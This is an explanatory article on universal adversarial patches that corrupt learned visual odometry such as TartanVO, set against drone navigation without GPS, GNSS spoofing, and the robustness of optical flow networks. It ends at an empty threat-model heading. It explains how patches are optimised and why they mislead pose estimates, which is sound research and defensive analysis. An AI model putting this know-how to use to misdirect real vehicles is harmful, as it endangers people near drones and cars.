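# Universal adversarial patches against learned visual odometry, and what they mean for navigation without GPS

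## Visual odometry and navigation without satellite positioning

Visual odometry (VO) estimates a camera's motion from its successive images. In *Physical Passive Patch Adversarial Attacks on Visual Odometry Systems*, Nemcovsky, Jacoby and colleagues (2022) found that one fixed pattern in the scene can make a neural network's motion estimates badly wrong. This matters most for drones, robots and cars that have no satellite fix to correct those estimates.

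Most drones use satellite positioning when it is available. Cameras supplement or replace it where the signal is missing or cannot be trusted. Satellite positioning and camera-based motion estimates fail in quite different ways, and much of the danger of manipulated camera images comes from that difference.

### Satellite positioning and how it fails

A global navigation satellite system (GNSS) is a set of satellites that broadcast the time and their own positions. The American GPS is one. A receiver notes when each signal arrives, compares that with the time of sending, and multiplies the delay by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. The trouble is the receiver's own clock, which is cheap: if it runs ahead by one microsecond, every distance comes out 300 metres wrong. So the receiver treats its clock error as one more unknown. For a satellite at the known position sᵢ,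 the measured distance is

ρᵢ = |x − sᵢ| + c·b

where x is the receiver's position (three coordinates), c the speed of light and b the clock error. Four unknowns need four equations, which is why, as Scientific American explains, at least four satellites must be in view.

*How Do You Measure Your Location Using GPS?*, a page from the American standards institute NIST, puts the accuracy of GPS at about 4.9 metres. Nearby buildings and trees make it worse. But each fix is an absolute position on the Earth, calculated without using the previous fix, so an error in one does not have to carry over to the next.

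Tunnels, roofs and tall buildings can block or reflect satellite signals, while jamming and spoofing are deliberate attacks. EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), a bulletin from the European aviation regulator, defines jamming as intentional radio interference that keeps receivers from locking onto the satellites. Spoofing is the broadcast of counterfeit signals, from which the receiver computes a false position or time. Flight crews usually notice jamming at once because their systems stop receiving. Spoofing can take longer to detect, so EASA considers it the greater safety risk. The crew or software of a spoofed vehicle has to reject the false position before any backup can help.

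"GPS-denied navigation" covers all of these cases, along with signals that are simply too weak to trust.

### Dead reckoning and drift

Without a position fix, a vehicle can navigate by dead reckoning, as sailors did, starting from a known position and adding up its movements since then. Roboticists call measuring these movements odometry, and they first did it by counting wheel turns.

Each measured movement has a small error, and these errors accumulate in the position estimate. If an odometer always reads 1% too long, the estimate is off by 10 metres after one kilometre and 20 metres after two. Random errors partly cancel, so their total tends to grow only with the square root of the number of steps. An uncorrected heading error of one degree shifts the estimate sideways by about 17 metres for each kilometre travelled.

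Over time, accelerometers track position much less accurately than wheels, because a computer must add up acceleration to get speed, then add up speed to get position. A constant accelerometer error b produces a position error of ½bt² after t seconds. If b is 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, the position error is 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten.

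A vehicle's position and orientation together are its *pose*, and the error that builds up in an estimated pose is called *drift*. Wheel odometry can drift so fast that the estimate is useless after a few metres, according to *Past, Present, and Future of Simultaneous Localization And Mapping*, a survey of robot mapping by Cadena, Carlone and colleagues (2016). Drift does not always grow, since a vehicle that turns back may undo part of it, but nothing in dead reckoning itself corrects the error.

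### Visual odometry and the missing scale

Visual odometry is dead reckoning with a camera. Classical software finds the same points in two overlapping images, calculates the camera rotation and movement that would shift the points that way, and repeats this for the next pair. In *learned* visual odometry, a trained neural network does the matching, the motion estimate, or both.

Either way, the output is relative motion. Each step can be written as a matrix Tₖ that combines one rotation and one translation. The pose after n steps, relative to the start, is the product T₁T₂…Tₙ. A rotation error in T₁ therefore rotates the whole later path, even if every later step is correct.

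Spagnolo, Čehovin Zajc and Dobrevski (2026), in *Evaluation of Image Matching Methods for Visual Odometry on UAVs*, tested visual odometry on synthetic aerial images of Ljubljana, Graz and Venice. The virtual camera pointed straight down and followed routes of 57 to 84 kilometres. The software was given the true length of each step, which made the task easier. With the best of five matching methods, the estimated direction of travel was off by 0.1 degrees or less on average. Spagnolo and colleagues still write that drift is "bound to happen" in a purely visual approach, and they plan to add matching against satellite images.

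That length had to come from somewhere, since one camera cannot supply it. A camera records the direction in which a point lies and not its distance. Imagine a drone that films a house from 50 metres away while flying past at 10 metres per second. A perfect one-tenth model of the house, filmed from 5 metres at 1 metre per second, would give exactly the same film. Scaramuzza and Zhang (2019), in *Visual-Inertial Odometry of Aerial Robots*, put this in one line:

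project(p) = project(s·p)

Multiplying the position of every point, measured from the camera, by the same number leaves the image unchanged. A single camera therefore gives the shape of a path but not its size, and researchers call the missing factor the *scale*. In their patch experiments, Nemcovsky and colleagues gave the network the true scale, reasoning that a vehicle can usually estimate it from its speed.

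A trained network can predict scale to some degree because its training scenes had known sizes. *FoundationVIO* (2026), which works with large networks of this kind, argues that no physical measurement constrains the prediction. It adds the usual remedy, an inertial measurement unit (IMU), which combines accelerometers with gyroscopes that measure rotation.

### Adding inertial sensors

Visual-inertial odometry (VIO) combines visual odometry with an IMU. The camera and the IMU have different weaknesses, as Scaramuzza and Zhang describe. Cameras perform poorly with blank surfaces, motion blur and extreme contrasts of light. An IMU does not depend on the scene, so a pattern on a wall cannot change its readings. It delivers around 1,000 readings a second, compared with roughly 100 images from a camera. But on its own it drifts quickly because of its biases, which are slowly changing offsets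 in its measurements. VIO software estimates those biases along with the pose and velocity.

The IMU also lets the software work out the scale of the visual path in metres. Its accelerometer measures in metres per second squared, so the software can stretch or shrink the path until the accelerations along it match the accelerometer's readings.

*Range-Visual-Inertial Odometry* (2021), a paper prompted by the design of Mars helicopters, points out that one camera and an IMU cannot determine scale while the acceleration stays constant. Roughly speaking, a constant acceleration and a constant sensor bias produce the same readings. The problem arises when a robot cruises steadily at one speed, as robots often do. The paper addresses this by adding a sensor that measures the range to the ground.

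Even with good scale, VIO gives only relative motion. Gravity shows which way is down, but Scaramuzza and Zhang list global position and heading among the things VIO cannot observe. The drift can be small. In 2016, Cadena and colleagues put it at under 0.5% of the distance travelled for good systems, or less than 5 metres per kilometre, and newer systems may do better. However, *Hierarchical Image Matching for UAV Absolute Visual Localization* (2025) and *SASGeo* (2026), two proposals for drones without GNSS, both start from the fact that VIO error keeps building up unless an outside reference corrects it.

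### Loop closure and map matching

Visual SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping) is visual odometry that also builds a map and uses it to correct the estimated path. The correction comes mostly from *loop closure*. When the camera returns to a mapped place, the software recognises it, calculates how far the estimate has drifted since the first visit, and adjusts the whole trajectory to fit, as *Semantic Visual Simultaneous Localization and Mapping* (2025) describes. Suppose a robot drives around a block and returns to its starting point, but its estimated position is 8 metres away. Once the software recognises the starting point, it can measure this error and spread the correction back along the route.

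Cadena and colleagues note that SLAM without loop closure reduces to odometry, which treats the world as an endless corridor. Plain visual-inertial odometry accumulates drift even when the sensor keeps passing the same spot. *Visual-Inertial Monocular SLAM with Map Reuse* (Mur-Artal and Tardós, 2016) describes a system that closes loops and reuses its map, and reports localisation without drift inside the mapped area. The system's typical scale error was 1% on 11 recorded drone flights.

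Loop closure works only when a robot returns to a place it has already visited, so it can't help a drone on a one-way flight over new ground. If two corridors look alike, the system may also match them falsely and add an error instead of removing one. For this reason, *The Revisiting Problem in Simultaneous Localization and Mapping* (2022) gives SLAM systems a separate stage that rejects false closures. The resulting position is still relative to the robot's own map, and so to its starting point. It becomes absolute only when someone ties that map to coordinates on the Earth.

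A camera can give an absolute position directly if the vehicle carries a map with known coordinates. The software matches the current view to part of the map. Many systems use satellite photographs as the map, which makes matching harder because the same field looks different in another season, in other light or from another height.

*Large-Scale Geometric Map-Based Localization of UAVs in GNSS-Denied Urban Environments* (Terlizzi and Fathian, 2026) presents a system in which a neural network marks the buildings in images from a downward-facing camera, and software joins the frames into a small local map. The system then compares the layout and shapes of neighbouring buildings with a public database of building outlines instead of with photographs. It placed the drone within 100 metres of its true position on all seven flights when the search area was 113 or 254 square kilometres, and on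 five of them when the area was 452. The errors in the successful trials ranged from about 4 to 41 metres.

That is mostly worse than GPS, and not obviously better than VIO on flights this short. The longest was 3.2 kilometres, and a drift of 0.5% over that distance, from a known start, comes to 16 metres. The map has the advantage on longer flights, or when the vehicle does not know where it started. A map match can also be wrong, and a wrong fix reported with high confidence may do more harm than no fix. *SASGeo* therefore proposes a rule that lets the system withhold an ambiguous fix.

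Vehicles can combine these methods, using VIO for quick updates and occasional satellite or map fixes to correct drift. If the fixes stop, the error from a wrong motion estimate can stay in the calculated position for the rest of the journey.

### Adversarial examples

Most errors in visual odometry come from bad light, blur or poor texture. An attacker can also cause them deliberately with an adversarial example, which is an input, here an image, altered to make a neural network's output wrong. The changes are often too small for a person to notice. Nemcovsky and colleagues credit the early work on adversarial examples to Szegedy and colleagues in 2013 and Goodfellow and colleagues in 2014.

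The attacker's main tool is the gradient, a list with one number for each pixel value in the image. Each number is the rate at which the network's error changes when that value alone changes slightly. Training also uses a gradient, but it is computed for the network's internal weights, which are adjusted to reduce the error. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels to increase the error, usually in many small steps with a new gradient computed after each.

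A little arithmetic shows why tiny changes can be enough. Call the image x, the change δ, the error L and the gradient g. For small changes,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ

If the attacker may change each value by at most ε, the best choice under this approximation is to add ε wherever the gradient is positive and subtract ε wherever it is negative. The error then rises by about ε times the sum of the absolute values in g. A colour image of 640 by 448 pixels, the size used in the 2022 patch experiments, has 860,160 such values, so the small increases add up. Random noise of the same strength raises the error through some values and lowers it through others, so most of its effect cancels.

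An adversarial patch changes only one region of the image but may change it drastically, so a person can print it. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) describes researchers who printed patches, stuck them on shop goods or clothing, and photographed or filmed the result, in one case from several angles and at distances between 0.3 and 1 metre.

Many of the best-known attacks target image classifiers, where an attack either changes the label or fails. Visual odometry instead outputs a rotation and a translation, which can be wrong by any amount. An error from one pair of images also carries into the positions that follow, because they are computed from the product T₁T₂…Tₙ.

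## How a neural network estimates camera motion, and how one image region can mislead it

TartanVO (Wang, Hu and Scherer, 2020), the network that Nemcovsky and colleagues attacked, consists of two neural networks run in sequence. The first, a *matching network*, compares two successive images and outputs the optical flow, the estimated shift of each pixel from one image to the next. The second, a *pose network*, uses the flow to estimate the camera's rotation and translation. A pattern on a wall could cause errors in either network.

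### From two images to one motion

TartanVO takes in two colour images of 640 by 448 pixels. Its matching network is PWC-Net, an optical flow network that Wang and colleagues adopted already trained. PWC-Net computes *features*, lists of numbers that describe the image around each point, at several resolutions. At the coarsest, even a large shift amounts to only a pixel or two, so the network can find it by comparing each point's features with those of nearby points in the other image. At each finer resolution, it corrects for the shift found so far and estimates what remains. The result is a grid of 160 by 112 flow vectors, one for every block of four by four pixels.

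Flow alone does not determine the motion, because a longer lens magnifies it. Wang and colleagues therefore attach two more numbers to each flow vector, in what they call the intrinsics layer. For a pixel at column x and row y they are

(x − oₓ)/fₓ and (y − o_y)/f_y

where f is the focal length in pixels and o the point where the lens axis meets the image. Together they give the direction of the line of sight through that pixel.

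The pose network, a modified version of the image network ResNet-50, shrinks this grid in stages and flattens the result into a single list of numbers. Three fully connected layers turn the list into a translation, and another three turn it into a rotation. Each output of a fully connected layer depends on every input, so every flow vector in the image can influence all six output numbers. Nothing in the architecture explicitly tests and rejects individual flow vectors, although training may teach the network to give some regions little weight.

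Wang and colleagues trained the system only on TartanAir, a synthetic dataset with more than 400,000 images. They first trained the pose network on correct flow, then trained both networks together with a loss that added the flow error to the motion error. Neither stage included deliberately corrupted flow. The pose network also doesn't seem to use the standard geometric method. When all the training images came from one camera, the intrinsics layer made almost no difference, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the network had learned a very different algorithm.

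One camera cannot measure scale, so the training loss ignores it:

L = | T̂/|T̂| − T/|T| | + | R̂ − R |

T̂ and R̂ are the estimated translation and rotation, and T and R are the true ones. Dividing each translation by its length leaves only its direction. In their tests, Wang and colleagues got the length by aligning the estimate with the true path. When the true scale is supplied, as in the patch experiments, a patch can change a step's estimated direction but not its length.

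On four test drives from KITTI, a standard set of car recordings, TartanVO's position drifted by 5.5% on average, against 12.2% for the classical system ORB-SLAM. Its rotation drift was much worse than ORB-SLAM's, at 3.05 degrees per 100 metres against 0.3. ORB-SLAM lost track on nine of 16 difficult synthetic paths, while TartanVO produced an estimate for all of them. These results are respectable for a system that uses only two images at a time and never revises its earlier estimates.

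### Matching points and taking a vote

Classical software matches distinctive points, such as corners, using a few hundred per image. The matches always include some errors, which most classical systems remove with RANSAC (random sample consensus), a method that Fischler and Bolles published in 1981.

Five matched points are enough to calculate a rotation and a direction of travel. RANSAC draws five matches at random, computes the motion they imply, and counts how many of the other matches fit that motion to within a pixel or so. It repeats this many times and keeps the motion that fits the most matches. It then discards the matches that don't fit and recalculates the motion from the rest.

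If a share w of the matches is correct, a draw of five contains only correct ones with probability w⁵. To get at least one clean draw with 99% certainty, the software needs

N = ln(0.01) / ln(1 − w⁵)

draws. With 22% of the matches wrong, 14 draws will do. With half of them wrong it takes about 146, which is still quick for a computer.

Classical systems choose the camera motion that the most matched points support, however little of the image those points cover, so a richly textured surface can have a disproportionate influence. But wrong matches change the result only if many of them agree on the same wrong motion. A patch fixed to a wall moves through the image exactly as the wall does, so correct matches on it support the correct motion. Patterns that fool classical systems mostly work in other ways, such as making two places look alike.

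### Learned weights and predicted 3D points

Newer learned systems put some of the geometry back. Teed and Deng (2021), in *DROID-SLAM*, keep a running estimate of the camera poses and of the depth at each pixel. From these the software calculates where each pixel should reappear in the other images. A network compares the features there and outputs a corrected position along with a confidence weight. A solver then looks for the poses and depths that minimise

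E = Σ w · |corrected position − position predicted from pose and depth|²

and the cycle starts again. The solving step is called bundle adjustment.

Like the RANSAC vote, the weight w limits the effect of wrong matches, but it can reduce a match's influence without discarding it entirely. Suppose 78 matches indicate a shift of 10 pixels and 22 wrong ones indicate 30. The plain average is 14.4 pixels. If the network gives the wrong matches a weight of 0.05 and the others a weight of 1, the weighted average is 10.3 pixels.

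*Deep Patch Visual Odometry* (Teed, Lipson and Deng, 2022) applies the same idea to 64 small squares chosen at random in each image. The paper calls these squares patches, but they are unrelated to adversarial patches. Its system, DPVO, leaves outlier rejection entirely to the network. An adversarial pattern that fills 22% of the image would contain about 14 of the 64 squares, and the estimate would then depend on the weights the network gives those 14.

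The same network computes those weights from the same image, so an attacker who knows the network could look for a pattern that produces both wrong matches and high confidence. Learned weights may offer protection, but they have to be tested against an attack designed to beat them.

A third family skips the explicit matching step. *DUSt3R*, as *HyVGGT-VO* (2026) describes it, predicts a 3D point for every pixel of an image pair in one pass, without the camera's calibration, and a later model, VGGT, also predicts camera poses. MASt3R-SLAM and VGGT-SLAM extend such models to long videos. The models usually output a confidence for each point, which later stages can use as a weight. Loop closure adds further checks, but these can fail even without an attacker. In *Evaluation of Monocular SLAM Systems on High-Altitude Nadir UAV Footage* (2026), MASt3R-SLAM required at least 10% of the points to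 match, and it accepted two views of Venice with a 19.9% match although the camera positions were 191 metres apart.

The leading family in 2026 depends on the test. In the benchmark *SpatialArena* (2026), VGGT-Ω, a newer relative of VGGT, ranks first on short and long sequences, and Pi-Long ranks first on the largest ones. On a set of indoor recordings in *Remember, Revisit, Revise* (2026), VGGT-Ω had a slightly lower average error (4.5 centimetres) than MASt3R-SLAM (4.7) and DROID-SLAM (4.9). Adding a memory module cut VGGT-Ω's error to 2.9 centimetres.

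Optimisation-based methods remain competitive, however. In *MetricTrail*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) improved DPVO with depth predictions from single images and reported the lowest average error on three sets of long recordings. On KITTI, the error was 14.05 metres, compared with 14.55 metres for the best competitor. Their solver treats the predicted depth as a soft constraint that evidence from several views can override.

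The drone footage is closest to navigation without GNSS, and the results there are less consistent. MASt3R-SLAM was the most accurate on one set of real flights, with DROID-SLAM close behind and DPVO unstable. On another set, DPVO and DROID-SLAM were the most accurate over an airfield. No system produced a usable path on the longest flights.

TartanVO feeds optical flow between two images into a plain pose network, and none of these leading systems does. Test results from TartanVO therefore can't show whether the other systems share a weakness found in it.

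### How a local pattern reaches the whole estimate

For small errors, the change in TartanVO's estimated motion is roughly a sum over the image:

Δ(motion) ≈ Σ Jₚ · ΔFₚ

ΔFₚ is the flow error at grid point p, and Jₚ measures how strongly the pose network's output responds to flow at that point. RANSAC sets the influence of a rejected match to zero, and DROID-SLAM and DPVO can reduce a match's influence by lowering its weight. In TartanVO, Jₚ is whatever the network learned in training. The grid has 17,920 points, so a patch that covers 22% of the image contains almost 4,000 of them. If the errors at those points all shift the motion estimate in the same direction, they add up.

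The pattern can also spoil the flow well outside the patch, because each layer of a matching network combines neighbouring values. After many layers, a feature depends on a wide area of the image, known as its *receptive field*, which can include the patch even when the feature is far from it.

Even small flow errors can mislead the network. The virtual drone in the synthetic tests flew at 5 metres per second about 50 metres from the patch. Its camera took 30 images per second with an 80-degree field of view, which gives a focal length of about 381 pixels. The drone moved 17 centimetres between images, which shifts a point on the wall by about 1.3 pixels if the drone flies sideways, and mostly by less if it flies towards the wall. A flow error of one pixel is therefore about as large as the shift the network uses to estimate the direction of travel from that wall. Nearer objects shift more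 and give a stronger signal.

### Patch attacks on optical flow

Ranjan, Janai and colleagues (2019) tested the first half of this chain, the matching network, on its own in *Attacking Optical Flow*. They optimised circular patches, covering 0.1% to 4.8% of the image, to make the estimated flow point opposite to the network's normal output. They measured the average end-point error, which is the mean distance in pixels between the estimated and true flow vectors.

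FlowNetC, an early flow network, has an *encoder-decoder* design, which compresses the image into a small set of features and then expands these into a flow field. A patch covering 0.1% of the image doubled its error, from 14.6 to 29.1 pixels, and a patch covering about 0.5% disturbed the flow in roughly half the image. Most of the error lay outside the patch. In one test, the error was 86 pixels over the whole image and 81 when Ranjan and colleagues excluded the patch.

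Pyramid networks were much less affected. PWC-Net's error rose by 13% with the largest patch, and the damage stayed inside the patch area. Two classical methods, LDOF and EpicFlow, were barely affected. But Ranjan and colleagues had optimised that patch against two neural networks, FlowNet2 and PWC-Net, and did not optimise one against the classical methods, so the result shows only that these methods resist a patch designed for other systems.

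A printed patch worked on FlowNetC too. The network's optical flow estimates broke down while the patch was in view and recovered when a person stepped in front of it. The evidence is video and example images, without error measurements.

Ranjan and colleagues looked for the source of the damage by giving the networks the same image of random noise twice, so that the true flow was zero everywhere. In FlowNetC, the disturbance from the patch had spread across the whole image by the end of the encoder, and the decoder amplified it. PWC-Net predicted large false motion at its coarse levels, with or without the patch, and mostly corrected it at the finer levels. The researchers attributed the damage to the encoder-decoder design.

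Schrodi, Saikia and Brox (2021) disagreed in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks* and gave a good counterexample. FlowNetS is also an encoder-decoder network, but it was fairly robust. It lacks FlowNetC's *correlation layer*, which compares the features of the two images to find matches.

Schrodi and colleagues also found that Ranjan and colleagues had mistakenly fed FlowNetC and FlowNet2 pixel values on a different numerical scale from the one used in training. After the correction, FlowNetC was still vulnerable, but most of the effect on FlowNet2 disappeared. The table gives errors in pixels before and after an attack with the largest patch. Ranjan and colleagues placed the patch at random, while Schrodi and colleagues report the error at the worst position in each image.

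| Network | Design | Ranjan and colleagues | Schrodi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | encoder-decoder with correlation layer | 14.6 → 95.3 | 11.5 → 52.0 |
| FlowNetS | encoder-decoder without it | not tested | 14.3 → 17.9 |
| FlowNet2 | several FlowNets combined | 11.9 → 59.6 | 10.1 → 13.4 |
| SpyNet | pyramid | 20.3 → 21.0 | 24.3 → 25.8 |
| PWC-Net | pyramid with correlation layers | 11.0 → 12.5 | 12.6 → 17.7 |
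| RAFT | repeated refinement | not tested | 5.9 → 9.0 |

Schrodi and colleagues then looked for the part of the network responsible. During an attack on FlowNetC, they replaced the correlation layer's output with the output it gives for a harmless noise patch. The error fell from 26 to 12.7 pixels, close to normal. The same swap in the branch that bypasses the correlation layer did not reduce the error.

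Their explanation is the *aperture problem*, an old difficulty in motion estimation. Someone watching a striped surface through a small hole can't tell whether it has moved by one stripe or two, because both look the same. The optimised patches contained similar repeated patterns. Each FlowNetC feature that enters the correlation layer depends on a window of only 31 by 31 pixels. Inside the patch, such a window contains only the repeated pattern, so many false matches look as good as the true one, and later layers spread the resulting errors. PWC-Net's window at its first correlation layer is 631 by 631 pixels, which includes much of the area around the patch.

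Two further experiments support this. In the first, a simple hand-drawn striped pattern did almost as much harm to FlowNetC as the optimised patch. In the second, Schrodi and colleagues made FlowNetC about as robust as PWC-Net by giving it a deeper encoder with a window of 103 pixels and better training, and they made the normally robust RAFT vulnerable by giving it FlowNetC's encoder. The case seems convincing for FlowNetC, because its vulnerability changed when they changed the suspected cause.

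A network that resists this kind of patch may still be vulnerable to other attacks. *A Perturbation-Constrained Adversarial Attack for Evaluating the Robustness of Optical Flow* (2022) describes the attack of Ranjan and colleagues as weak because it was designed to work in the real world, and proposes a stronger one for measuring robustness. Schrodi and colleagues could make flow networks output almost any flow they wanted by faintly changing the whole image, provided they had the exact images in advance. Faint changes meant to work on all images had little effect.

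### Why TartanVO is vulnerable all the same

TartanVO's matching network is PWC-Net, one of the more robust designs. Yet a universal patch more than doubled TartanVO's position error on synthetic flights that were not used to make the patch.

Patch size probably explains part of the difference. The patch covered 22.2% of the image on average in the synthetic tests, compared with at most 4.8% in the flow tests. When Nemcovsky and colleagues reduced the coverage to 7.5%, the added error fell from 137% of the normal error to 20%. The pattern's design also matters, because random patterns of the same size did not increase the error.

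The aperture explanation fits less well here. If the large patch were square, it would be about 250 pixels wide in TartanVO's input, much less than PWC-Net's 631-pixel window. In principle, that gives the network enough context to resolve a repeated pattern, but pixels near the edge of a receptive field tend to have little influence, so the useful window may be much smaller. PWC-Net is also only relatively sturdy, since Schrodi and colleagues found that its error could rise by about 40% at the worst patch position.

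The two attacks also had different goals. Ranjan and colleagues tried to reverse the flow, averaged over the image. Nemcovsky and colleagues optimised their patch through both networks at once to maximise the error in the final position. Such a patch can work by causing small flow errors at every step, in the directions to which the pose network is most sensitive. The average flow error could easily fail to reveal this, because an error of one pixel may be as large as the signal.

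This suggests that the pose network contributes to the error, since it takes in the whole flow field and has no explicit way to reject a bad region. That is plausible but still an inference, because Nemcovsky and colleagues measured the error in the estimated path and did not report the flow errors or test the two networks separately. The PWC-Net inside TartanVO also differs from the one in the flow tests, because Wang and colleagues trained it further together with the pose network, which may have made it more or less vulnerable to a patch.

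The swap that Schrodi and colleagues used on FlowNetC could distinguish between the two explanations. An experimenter would attack TartanVO as before, but replace the flow outside the patch with flow from a run without the patch, then pass the combined flow to the pose network. If the motion estimate stays wrong, the flow inside the patch is enough to mislead the pose network. If the estimate recovers, the patch must also have corrupted PWC-Net's flow outside the patch.

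## What counts as a universal patch attack

Nemcovsky and colleagues call their patch universal because they computed one pattern for a set of flights and tested it on flights outside that set. Other researchers use the word for a pattern that works in any scene, or for one that works on any network. A patch can meet one of these definitions without meeting the others.

### From faint noise to a printed patch

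Early attacks computed a new change for each image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single faint change that would fool an image classifier on almost any photograph. They wanted a change v, with one number for each pixel value, that meets two conditions:

‖v‖ ≤ ξ

P( k(x + v) ≠ k(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here x is an image drawn at random from a large collection, and k(x) is the label the classifier gives it. The limit ξ keeps the change faint. The second condition requires the label to change for a fraction of at least 1 − δ of the images. So "universal" meant "for most images from a stated collection", and *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) still defines it that way.

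Their software goes through a sample of images one at a time. If the current v does not fool the classifier on an image, the software finds the smallest extra change that does, adds it to v, and pulls the result back within the limit. It stops once v fools the classifier on enough of the sample. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used a sample of 10,000 images and let each pixel value change by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. When they tested the resulting v on 50,000 new images, it changed the label on 78% to 94% of them, depending on which of six networks they attacked. For one network, a v computed from only 500 images worked on more than 30% of the new ones, even though those 500 could cover at most half of the 1,000 image categories.

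Because v covers every pixel, an attacker would normally have to add it after the camera has recorded the image. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, gave up on faintness and replaced one region of the image completely. They optimised a pattern p to make the classifier report a chosen label ŷ:

p̂ = argmax E[ log Pr( ŷ | A(p, x, l, t) ) ]

A(p, x, l, t) is the image x with the patch p inserted at position l after a transformation t, such as a rotation or a change of size. E is the average over random images, positions and transformations. Averaging over many images favours a pattern that does not depend on any particular background. In one demonstration, a network called VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When the printed patch was placed on the table, the label changed to "toaster", with 99% confidence.

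Brown and colleagues suggest that the patch fools a classifier because it is more conspicuous to the network than any real object. On their account, a classifier must give one label to a picture that may contain several things, so it learns to pick out the most conspicuous. This explanation does not apply to visual odometry, which outputs no such label. Nemcovsky and colleagues nevertheless used the same method of optimising one pattern over many situations, in their case by summing the position errors from a set of flights.

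In its attack taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST (2025) classes universal patch attacks as evasion, in which the attacker changes a trained model's input but not the model itself. NIST treats universal perturbations as a form of "functional attack", which an attacker optimises for a set of data rather than for each data point. NIST also calls an attack physically realizable if people can feasibly carry it out in the physical world. These definitions don't specify what the set of data must contain.

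### Universal over what?

A patch against visual odometry could be universal over camera positions, paths, lighting, places or types of camera. To support a claim that a patch is universal over one of these conditions, researchers have to vary that condition, keep some examples out of the optimisation, and test the patch on those examples.

Work on other robots shows how much the choice matters. In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attacks in Embodied Vision Navigation* (2024), the researchers generated 120 views of a television, optimised a patch on 20, and tested it on the other 100. The detector missed the television in 89% of the new views. That patch is universal over camera positions around one object. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) sets a wider goal of finding one patch that works across time, viewpoints and scene arrangements. It targets robots controlled by vision-language-action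 models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. *TRAP* (2026) extends this goal to different instructions for the same kind of robot, and reports that a single patch is hard to find when the instructions refer to things in the scene.

A perturbation that works on many images may work less well on other networks. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested each of their perturbations on the five networks it was not made for. The one made for VGG-F fooled that network on 93.7% of images, but fooled VGG-16 on only 42.1%. The one made for VGG-16 worked best on other networks, fooling each of them on at least 55% of images. Based on these results, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call their perturbations "doubly universal", to some extent, over images and networks. NIST calls success on another network *transferability*. *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based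 Tasks* (Sharma, Bian and colleagues, 2022) merges the two ideas by defining a universal attack as one whose performance does not depend on the image "or the model". It is clearer to use "universal" for inputs and "transfer" for networks.

Nemcovsky and colleagues write that the scope of universality depends on "the domain and data distribution" of the set of paths, and in their tests that set was narrow. The 100 simulated flights were each about 10 metres long and began at ten points on a ring 50 metres in front of one wall. Each point was 10 degrees off the line perpendicular to the patch, so the ring's radius was 50 × tan 10°, or about 8.8 metres, and neighbouring points were about 5.4 metres apart. For each test, the researchers held out all the flights from one starting point, so the camera saw the wall from a new position, but one close to positions they had used to make the patch.

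The recorded indoor flights all faced one screen, from starting points 7.2 metres away. Nemcovsky and colleagues optimised separate patches for the simulated wall and the indoor screen. They do not report testing either patch on the other surface, against other networks, or under changed lighting. Their result is universal across camera positions and the short paths flown from them, but only for one surface, so it is unknown whether a patch would work on another building.

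Raising the error on average is also different from raising it for most flights. Researchers can count the share of images that fool a classifier, but for visual odometry, Nemcovsky and colleagues report the average error over the test flights, with its standard deviation. If ten flights normally have equal errors, and a patch multiplies the error by ten on one flight and does nothing on the other nine, the average error rises by 90%. The share of flights that a patch makes substantially worse would be closer to the original meaning of "universal".

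### Static patches and other ways to mislead a camera

*Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 94 attacks, distinguishes digital attacks, which change the input image's pixels directly, from physical attacks, which change only objects or surroundings. In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds on networks that plan a car's path. In the digital version, the attacker intercepts the camera feed and computes a new faint change for every image. In the physical version, one patch on a nearby vehicle has to work in every scene.

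Bouzidi and colleagues inserted that patch into the images with software, as researchers often do. This can still be a fair test of a physical attack if the patch looks the way a real surface could. The pattern must stay the same in every frame, appear in the right perspective, and be no brighter than white paint or darker than black paint would be in the same light. Nemcovsky and colleagues enforced the brightness limit by computing how an all-black and an all-white patch would look from each camera position.

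A static patch shares the wall's motion, so correct matches on it do no harm to visual odometry. When a projected image or other pattern moves on its own, even a perfect matching network would track it correctly and pass on motion that isn't the camera's. A passing lorry can cause the same error without any adversarial pattern. In *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues, 2023), a second drone carries the printed patches and can choose which one to show and from where. Unlike someone who puts up a poster, this attacker can react to what the target drone does.

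Leaves, shadows and shop signs can also confuse visual odometry. A patch differs because somebody optimised its pattern to raise the error.

### Any error or a chosen error

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong output, a targeted one only with the output that the attacker chose. For a classifier f, Guesmi and colleagues write these goals as f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) and f(x + δ) = t. The first formula is of little use for visual odometry, since almost any change to the image shifts the estimate by a hair. With q̂ for the estimated end position, q for the true one and q* for one that the attacker has chosen, the goals become

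untargeted: make |q̂ − q| as large as possible

targeted: make |q̂ − q*| as small as possible

The 2022 patch was untargeted, meaning that a 6-metre error counted the same whether it was to the left, to the right or too high. Nemcovsky and colleagues warn that such a patch could put a vehicle on a collision course, but their objective did not favour collisions, so whether one occurred would depend on what was in the vehicle's path.

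Hanfeld and colleagues made a targeted attack on a different kind of network, which estimates a person's position so that a small drone can follow them. Their patches make the network output a position the attacker has chosen, and the drone flies accordingly. They object to untargeted attacks because the attacker cannot control the outcome and "might even improve the performance" of the network. In visual odometry, this could happen whenever the error from the patch was in the opposite direction to the existing drift.

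The distinction between targeted and untargeted attacks is not always sharp. Bouzidi and colleagues reward certain kinds of dangerous plan, such as driving on regardless of traffic, leaving the lane or braking suddenly, but they do not specify an exact path. An untargeted attack can also have a consistent result. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that their perturbations pushed most images towards a few "dominant labels", which they had not chosen in advance. A patch might likewise push most motion estimates in one direction. Nemcovsky and colleagues report the size of the errors but not their direction, so their results do not show whether this happens.

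### The threat model

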